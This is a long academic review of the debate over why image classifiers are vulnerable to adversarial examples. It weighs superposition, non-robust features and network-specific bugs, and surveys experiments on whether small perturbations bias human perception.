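The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. However, part of the correlation at the tightest bottleneck comes from the geometry. In two dimensions, an attack that moves the representation towards the target can stray in only one other direction. If the class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, shifts that are random except for a lean towards the target would give a correlation of roughly 0.6.

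The accuracies are a bigger problem for the view that superposition is the main cause. With ten dimensions for ten classes, there was little interference in the final layer, yet the attack still cut accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from the same experiment that the vulnerability is not just a side effect of a weaker network, because accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the bottleneck tightened, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. That is reasonable, but reducing the crowding in the final layer also did almost nothing for robustness. The earlier layers may still have been crowded, and the correlations do not measure interference there.

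A network can also be crowded without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with no inserted bottleneck and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions holding 95% of the representation's variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerability, whereas Tanay and Griffin expected regularisation to reduce it. But the correlation describes the form that successful attacks take, so we can't infer from it whether weight decay made attacks more likely to succeed.

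Gorton and Lewis also studied earlier layers of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with various budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each activation vector using only a few of them. Accurate approximation should be harder when a network packs more features together. For any fixed number of directions, the autoencoders approximated the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

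They could think of no other change in the networks that would produce this result. But robust networks may discard fine detail, which would make their activations easier to rebuild regardless of how the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also object that the measurement has untested confounds. Gorton and Lewis report a further sign of interference. In a standard network, PGD increased the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from about 126 to 351 per image. An attack that works by activating many overlapping features could produce this increase, but so might a perturbation that introduced many non-robust features.

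### Adversarial training and the number of features

If interference between features causes the weakness, adversarial training should reduce that interference. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks, although eliminating it took attacks with an L2 norm 80% as large as the input's. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and the standard networks they examined had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, which is another sign that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

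Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which predict well but which a small perturbation can reverse. On this account, the network then has fewer features to store, so they don't need to overlap as much. To test this, Elimadi made data with 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of these levels, networks with standard training kept all 100.

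The set-up of this demonstration made the outcome likely. The attacker's budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's L2 norm, while a weak feature can never exceed 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. The networks also only reconstructed their inputs, so there were no labels for a feature to predict, and a feature's size was used as a stand-in for its robustness. Elimadi acknowledges that the result needs testing in real networks.

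Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They trained sparse autoencoders on a network's activations and calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the total activity. From these shares, they defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active directions count as 4 effective features, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, the four count as only about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

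Adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to 100% on simple two-class tasks, but could lower it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity has to drop some.

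These results may be consistent with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes and may have had no spare capacity. But they contradict the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. A defender of the theory could reply that a network may gain features and still arrange them so that an attacker finds fewer useful overlaps. That is plausible given the toy results, but it means that counting features can't show whether the theory is right.

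### A sufficient cause or the main one

The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. In the four-feature network, the attack works because two features share a dimension, and it fails once they no longer do. Stevinson and colleagues say explicitly that superposition is not a necessary cause. They suspect that it may be the main cause in networks short on capacity and a secondary one elsewhere.

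The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that crowding isn't necessary for the weakness. A network could give each of its thousands of weakly predictive inputs a separate dimension, with no interference, and an attacker could still reverse the answer by shifting them all.

Gorton and Lewis base their stronger claim partly on how much superposition could explain, including transfer between models, the noisy look of perturbations and the drop in ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness. But other theories explain many of the same facts. Gorton and Lewis also concede that they can't estimate how much superposition contributes in real networks, because they can't change it directly and see whether robustness changes too. In their ResNet18 experiment, they compared networks that differed in robustness and inferred the amount of superposition in each.

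Shi and colleagues conclude that the controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks. They point out that even the best control, which uses as many dimensions as classes, increases the network's capacity as well as reducing overlap. A more convincing experiment would reduce the overlap in an image classifier of fixed width, preserve its ordinary accuracy and check whether attacks become harder. Until someone does this, superposition is a demonstrated cause of vulnerability in toy networks but at most a plausible contributor in image classifiers.

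### How this differs from non-robust features

The superposition and non-robust feature explanations are compatible. The data might contain many fragile but predictive patterns, and a network that stored them all would have crowded representations. Elimadi's proposal combines the two explanations in this way. Both also attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the data, either because networks learn the same features from it or because its correlations lead them to arrange those features similarly.

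The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on the data and the permitted perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it also depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust when its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision and fragile when it overlaps with them. If so, adding dimensions could make a network more robust without any change in the data. On the non-robust feature account, extra dimensions alone should not help, because the fragile patterns would still be useful for prediction.

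The theories also differ on what a perturbation contains. Raising the third input in the four-feature example adds no evidence for class 2. A new network trained on such examples with the label "class 2" could learn a false association between the third input and that class. But the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on seemingly mislabelled images learned to recognise real images, so interference alone can't explain their result.

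However, the best attack in the example combines interference with real evidence for class 2, because it also raises the second input. A new network could learn from that evidence. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation for the result of Ilyas and colleagues, in which perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they do not test it. A test would have to separate changes to the target's own features from changes to features that merely overlap with them, and train a new network on each.

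## Whether the exploited features are real

On the feature view, a perturbation that makes a network label a dog as a frog contains something that real frogs have. A new network should therefore be able to learn from such perturbations alone and then recognise ordinary photographs of frogs. If the attack instead exploits a defect of one network, a second network should learn nothing useful from the perturbations. The superposition account allows a mixture of the two. The theorems about general limits don't settle the question, because they concern only how close errors are to ordinary inputs.

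The main evidence for the feature view comes from two training sets that Ilyas and colleagues relabelled, giving every image the label the attacker was aiming for. Networks trained on the random set classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and those trained on the deterministic set classified 43.7%. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. Two comments suggested ways a network could learn from such data that might not involve fragile features.

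### Leaks from robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much faint traces of robust features could contribute to these results. He needed features whose robustness he could prove, so he used the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so an attacker can change it by at most the L2 budget times the length of the weight vector, and this limit can be calculated without running an attack.

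Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten features. The classifier trained on the random set got 23.5% of ordinary test images right, and the one trained on the deterministic set got 6.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so these ten features could account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance (13.5 of 53.3 points). Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. His experiment shows that the information is available in the random set, but not whether the networks of Ilyas and colleagues used it.

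Engstrom and colleagues replied that the concern was valid and was partly why they built the deterministic set, where robust features point to the wrong label. Goh's result on that set is below chance, as expected, and he concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

Nakkiran points out an unpleasant corollary. Suppose someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label. A network trained on these images will learn to associate each class's fragile patterns with the label of the class before it. Going by the 43.7% figure, it would label 43.7% of real photographs as the class before their own, although a person inspecting the training set would find nothing wrong.

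### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set.

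In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.0% of real digits correctly. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace first matched the average brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to those of the digits.

Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one model acquires another's behaviour by training on its outputs. The wrong labels came from a trained network, so they carry information about that network. In his view, the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, and this kind of learning does not require perturbations.

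Engstrom and colleagues agree that something passes from the old network to the new one, and argue that it must be useful features. Their experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be inheriting weights, and if it inherited useless features, it would do badly on real photographs. They suggest that Wallace's first network labelled a horse in a field "frog" because it had associated green backgrounds with frogs. The new network would then have learned the same association, which does help it recognise frogs.

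This reply is persuasive for Wallace's image experiments, but he also gives a small example in which the data has no real features to inherit. He scattered 32 points in a square, gave them random labels and trained a network to fit all of them. He then trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions. The second network matched 23 of the 32 original labels, where guessing would match about 16. Since the labels were random, it can only have learned where the first network's boundary lay.

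The same thing probably doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results. A few dozen points can trace much of a boundary in two dimensions, but Engstrom and colleagues note that a deep network is flexible enough to fit more arbitrary labels than its training set contains, so consistent answers on that many images need not determine its boundary. The original team also pointed out that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples count against this explanation.

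Wallace's experiments also don't explain the deterministic set. His mislabelled horse may have had some froglike features to begin with, but every dog in the deterministic set is labelled "frog", whether or not it has such features.

### Superficial correlations

Engstrom and colleagues also replied to Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who saw the non-robust feature hypothesis as one instance of a familiar problem. Models rely on superficial correlations in their training data and fail when those correlations change. An attacker looks for the change that harms the model's performance most.

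Hendrycks and Gilmer described an experiment in which researchers passed ImageNet photographs through a filter that removes all but the finest detail. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but networks trained and tested on them identified the right class, out of 1,000, about half the time. Standard networks are also sensitive to perturbations made of medium and fine detail, but not to smooth ones.

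This may be the cleanest evidence that there are useful patterns people do not notice. The patterns occur in ordinary photographs, and no attack or trained network put them there. But it doesn't follow that adversarial perturbations consist of the same patterns.

Hendrycks and Gilmer also criticised the field's focus on tiny perturbations. Adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They took this as a sign that the training replaces one set of superficial cues with another. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of perturbations. They welcomed the filtered images as support for their thesis, and said that most researchers had previously treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have.

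If fragile patterns are ordinary correlations, they should sometimes mislead a network without any attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones. Any two models that make different mistakes will produce a set like this, so its existence proves little. The paper's more important claim is that it has causal evidence for how non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images.

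### Whether other kinds of learning can use them

All of the networks so far learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* proposes a stricter test, on which a pattern is truly useful only if several different kinds of learning benefit from it. The paper compares ordinary supervised learning with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture come from the same original;
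- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

Each method learned from a robust or a non-robust version of the training set, made the same way as those of Ilyas and colleagues. A linear classifier then predicted the class from the resulting representation. To make the methods comparable, the paper divides each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images, and reports the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.672 and 0.134. For a method that is normally 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.307 means an accuracy of about 25%, which is low but still above the 10% expected from guessing.

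The original non-robust set came from a supervised network, which may have given supervised learning an advantage, so the paper also extracted non-robust features from the other kinds of network. Each method seems to have its own fragile patterns. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning, but 18.7% under supervised learning and close to 10% under masked image modelling.

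Adversarial examples followed the same division, transferring well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both had the same architecture. But the division is not absolute. An attack on the contrastive training objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified version that pushed the representation away from its original value reduced it to 33.2%. A direct attack on classification reduced it to below 1%.

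The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning, and compares them to backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a meaningless mark to the training images of one class, so that the model learns to associate the mark with that class. The mark helps the model classify the tampered data but is unrelated to what the class is.

This analogy fails in an important respect, because non-robust features help classify photographs that the attacker has not touched and a planted mark does not. It is also unclear whether a real pattern has to be useful to every training method. Contrastive learning heavily crops its training images and changes their colours, so its objective gives little reward for learning features that these changes destroy. A faint texture that distinguishes dogs from cats may not help a network fill in a missing patch. When these methods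 fail to learn a pattern, that is evidence about what their objectives reward, and the pattern may still be in the photographs.

Still, it is reasonable to ask for more than predictive power before calling a feature real. If most photographs of birds were taken with long lenses, which blur the background in a characteristic way, the blur would predict "bird" in new photographs from the same sources. It would count as a useful feature even though it comes from the photographers' choice of lens. A pattern's usefulness to supervised classifiers therefore shows that it is really in the data, but not that it belongs to the things in the pictures. Testing on images from the same sources as the training images can't distinguish the two cases.

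### Fragile pieces of robust features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. This texture is easy to alter and looks like noise when a perturbation adds it alone, but it normally occurs with the shape of a whole dog. They call such features entangled with robust ones, unlike artefacts that have no connection with what people see.

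To look for entanglement, they used the random and deterministic sets to train networks to rely on non-robust features, then tested those networks on images rebuilt to preserve only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the non-robust features were all unconnected artefacts, these images should not contain them, and the networks should do no better than guessing.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the random set scored 21% to 23% on the rebuilt images. Leaked robust features could explain that result. Networks trained on the deterministic set, where such leaks should lower the score, scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored 22% to 24%, while guessing would score 11% if the classes are equally common. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as lower bounds because the same networks had also learned to associate robust features with the wrong labels.

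The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test depends on the rebuilt images containing no independent fragile patterns. If some remain, a network could beat chance without any entanglement. The experiment makes it likely that some non-robust features are connected to visible ones, but it can't show what share of them are.

Standard networks share some features but also rely on others that are more particular to each network. Springer and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from one network's features and gave them to a separately trained standard network. It classified 58.3% correctly when the first network was also standard, and 79.9% when the first had been adversarially trained with a tiny L2 budget of 1/16. Adversarial examples made against such slightly robust networks also transferred better, and much better when the attacks were targeted.

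### Sorting features from bugs

Nakkiran had to search deliberately for adversarial examples that work as bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, asks how often an ordinary attack produces them. The method is to show each adversarial example to four other networks, which have the same design and training as the target but different random starting weights. Averaging their outputs gives a set of class probabilities f̃. The score for an adversarial example x + δ is

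JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x + δ) ) / ρ,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ρ is its average value for pairs of natural images from the original and target classes. A score of 1 means that the four networks see as much difference as they would between an ordinary dog and an ordinary frog. A score near 0 means that they hardly react, so the example is a bug of the target network.

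Two checks support this reading. In the paper's replication, networks trained on ordinary relabelled sets reached 62.0% accuracy on real test images when the new labels were random and 33.4% when they were deterministic. When the sets consisted of non-transferring examples, made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes of the kind used in training also undid most of the bugs. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferring ones kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

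The paper then ran a 100-step PGD attack with L∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10. (Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The "robust set" is the paper's own version of the training set with only robust features.)

| Budget | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Standard, on robust set | Adversarial |
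|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

For a standard network, most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 are. House-number images showed the same trend. The paper infers that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than features do, and that gradient attacks tend to use features once the budget allows it.

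The number of images with a bug roughly doubled between 1/255 and 3/255, from about 18 to 36 in every 100, even though bugs made up a smaller share of the successful attacks. Their share fell because the attack's success rate on the standard network rose faster, from about 28% of images to about 90%. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where their share is near zero. Nakkiran searched for them at that budget and found one for almost every image.

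The threshold is also strict. In a two-class problem, the four networks might usually be 98% confident of the right answer. With the usual definition of the distance, an attack that reduces their confidence to 94% already scores about 0.10, and one that reduces it to 90% scores about 0.16. The second attack would not count as a bug, although it only makes the other networks slightly less confident. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD at 8/255 fooled a fresh network only about half the time. Many adversarial examples probably lie between the two types, and the paper accepts that there is a continuous spectrum.

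Sharpness-aware training provides further evidence that there are two weaknesses. It reduced the share of bugs at small budgets, but the average L2 size of the perturbation needed to manipulate features was 0.38, the same as with standard training. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. It also protected against bugs, which isn't obvious from the table because the attack succeeded much less often against the adversarially trained network.

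All of this assumes that networks of the same design, trained on the same data, learn the same predictive features. The paper uses convolutional networks partly because earlier work had found that their decision boundaries vary little from one run to the next, and it says the assumption may fail for other architectures. A real pattern that only one network happened to learn would wrongly count as a bug, and a flaw that the shared design produces in every network would wrongly count as a feature. Superposition may be such a flaw, since attacks on crowded toy networks can transfer almost every time.

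### Why robust datasets give so little robustness

Standard training on a robust set gives a network much less robustness than adversarial training does. In the replication by *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the two networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images (84.5% and 87.8%), but under attack they diverged:

| Budget | Standard training on robust set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
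| 3/255 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 2.0% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 1.7% | 14.2% |

These figures don't contradict the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because they got that result with an L2 budget of 0.5, much smaller than the L2 change of up to 1.7 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had found a similar weakness with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is less likely than PGD alone to overstate a network's robustness. At a perturbation size of 4/255, a supervised network trained on a robust set kept 12.4% accuracy, and a contrastive network kept 0.2%. The supervised figure was only 4.3% when training left out random flips and crops. The paper concludes that robust features are not enough to make a model robust, and that the model has weaknesses of its own that need separate treatment.

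If that were the whole explanation, attacks on a network trained on the robust set should mostly find bugs. But in the table of bug shares, only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 fall below the threshold. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* therefore argues that non-robust features have come back. The paper checked this by using the new network to build a second "robust" set with the same procedure. The resulting images looked like their random starting pictures, as they do when the procedure uses a standard network.

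The proposed reason is entanglement, meaning that an image rebuilt to contain the shape of a dog also contains the fragile details that go with it. Standard training doesn't stop a network from using those details instead of the shape. A dataset can make robust features available, but the features a network uses also depend on how it processes the image.

This account is plausible, but the metric can't fully confirm it. Rebuilding the images may have introduced patterns that no photograph contains. Every network trained on those images could learn these patterns, and an attack that exploited them would then score highly, as if it had manipulated a feature of natural images. One could check this by training a new network on adversarial examples for the robust-set network and testing it on real photographs.

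### What is settled and what would decide the rest

Perturbations from ordinary attacks carry information about the classes. Four teams have trained networks on versions of the deterministic set and obtained accuracies of 21.9% to 43.7%, well above the 10% expected by chance. Leaked robust features can't explain this, and distillation explains it only if what passes between the networks helps to classify real photographs. Some adversarial examples carry no such information, and this is equally well established.

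Researchers don't yet know how much of the weakness comes from features and how much from bugs at a given budget. A direct test would sort successful adversarial examples into bands by their score, build a deterministic set of equal size from each band, and train networks of a different design on each set. If networks trained on the middle bands learned as much about real images as those trained on the top band, most ordinary attacks would be exploiting features. If only networks trained on the top band learned anything about real images, the current threshold would be misclassifying many bugs as features.

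Even that would not show whether the patterns belong to the objects or only to the way people photographed them. Testing this would require photographs from new sources, with different cameras, backgrounds and image compression. Only patterns that belong to the dogs and frogs themselves should still help a network classify those photographs.

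## Whether people also respond to these patterns

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. If they are right, a network that relies on these features is using real evidence that people lack. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, takes up this possibility as a problem for the philosophy of science. But the training experiments described so far tested only networks, so finding out whether people respond to these patterns requires experiments on people.

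Experiments with people can support three different claims. The first is that people can detect a pattern, meaning they can see it or tell which class it suggests. The second is that the pattern biases people, making them slightly more likely to give one answer than another. The third is that it causes them to misclassify the image, giving the wrong label even though the right one is available.

### Guessing the machine's label

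*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, without a time limit, on 1,800 people recruited online. In most of them, participants saw an image that had fooled a network and guessed which label the network had given it. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

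Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants beat chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure hides how often people disagree with the network. In the experiments with 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on just 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By the same rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement in each experiment:

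| Images | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels (two experiments) | 10.1% and 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
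| 3D objects with an altered texture | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but often only slightly. Only the last three rows involve adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the abstract patterns and the static have no true class. The attacks in those rows also visibly changed the images. The attack on digits changed up to 14% of the pixels, and some of the patches on photographs look like miniature versions of the target object.

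Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. For example, one pattern that a network labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve. That makes "volcano" an easy guess when the other labels are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". To test this suspicion, the researchers showed ten of the patterns to two groups of 100 people, who chose from four labels, so chance was 25%. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the alternatives shared visual features with the pattern. The researchers also made new static-like images that fooled networks, and agreement on these was at chance.

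The experimenters made the test demanding by picking confusing, similar-looking alternatives. Even so, the network labelled the same patterns with over 99% confidence when it had 999 alternatives. That confidence is less impressive than it sounds, because the patterns came from a search for images that would produce it. People can evidently detect something in many of these images that fits the network's label, but seldom enough to identify the class.

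Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label either way. They also doubt that people could detect faint perturbations spread over a whole photograph, such as the one that made a network label a panda a gibbon. They attribute this partly to the limits of human eyesight, since such a perturbation can be smaller than one brightness step on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes perfectly well.

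### Small shifts in judgement

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested perturbations of whole photographs. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, all with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The L∞ limit was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the perturbations. The researchers showed 38 people each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and had them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

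A perturbation could cause errors simply by making a photograph harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation kept its size and texture but changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one participant working on one pair of classes.

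Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations. Their first experiment has the same design and participant numbers as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, so the data are probably the same and it shouldn't count as a replication.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran a version in which neither answer was right. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and ask people to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, which poorer image quality alone would not explain. The effect was statistically reliable only when they answered quickly.

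Whether these people misclassified anything depends on how the correct label is defined. If it is whatever people answer, no answer can be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people give with unlimited time, and argue that their perturbations generally don't change it. However, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people a cat-or-dog task without a time limit and still found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. They caution that perturbations of this size may obscure details that people need to tell cats from dogs.

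Their main experiments avoid this problem by using much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In one, both pictures showed, say, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
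- In another, one perturbation pushed the picture towards a wrong class, and the other was a mirror image of the same perturbation.
- In the last, the two perturbations pushed the picture towards different wrong classes, and participants judged its resemblance to each class in turn.

On average across the budgets, people chose the picture the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% by chance. The last experiment is the most convincing because participants' answers changed with the class named in the question. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted picture would have given the same answer whichever class was named.

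Even a budget of 2/255 had a reliable effect. In the last experiment, people chose the attacker's class 52% of the time at that budget, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. These rates would result if the perturbation determined 4 in 100 of people's choices and about 71 in 100 of the network's, and the rest were made by coin toss.

There is good evidence that small perturbations bias people, but not that they make people misclassify images. When participants labelled single images, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

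The direction of the bias fits the view that perturbations contain real features of the target class. We wouldn't expect a bug in one network to make a picture look slightly more like a cat to a person. But both teams attacked several networks at once, which favours patterns that the networks share. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The fewer networks they attacked, the less doglike the perturbed picture appeared. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how people would respond to an attack on a single network.

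People may also be responding to edges, which are more visible than a faint texture. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with a convolutional network and with a self-attention network, a type that includes vision transformers. Both networks were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. People preferred the self-attention version as an example of the target class, by 0.91 standard deviations. Its perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had more of them, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

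### Images that only the network recognises

People can also fail to recognise an image that a network represents as an ordinary object. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as a pure yellow light and a matching mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network.

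They matched the activations by gradient descent, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their robust training set, but started from random noise instead of another photograph. Later stages receive only those activations, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original. If people ignore the same differences between images that the network ignores, they should recognise the metamer too.

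About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image followed by a noise mask and chose from 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. For ten image classifiers, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. The ten included the two networks that then ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting brain responses to images. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two speech-recognition networks, for which people had to match each metamer to one of 793 words.

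Late-stage metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because they look the same to the network but different to people. Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network, and across all the metamers these networks' recognition rates closely tracked people's. Metamers therefore seem mostly to expose quirks of individual networks, which makes them closer to adversarial bugs than to predictive patterns in the data. They are weak evidence that people cannot perceive useful non-robust features.

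Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks, whereas training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Still, people often failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks. Robustness itself does not seem to explain the improvement. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and one had much more recognisable metamers.

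People might have similar quirks, but this method can't generate metamers for a person because it requires access to internal activations and weights. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses feedback from human observers instead.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

If adversarial training makes networks rely more on patterns that people can recognise, attacks on those networks should also affect people more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose from nine animal categories.

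The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising an object. Still, 30 is a large perturbation budget. Spread evenly, it would change every colour value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it is roughly two and a half times the largest L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows at this image size.

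Perturbations made with a standard network had little effect on people. When they were made with a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. Random guessing among nine categories would give 89%, so the original animal had almost no influence on the answers. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image unrecognisable. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

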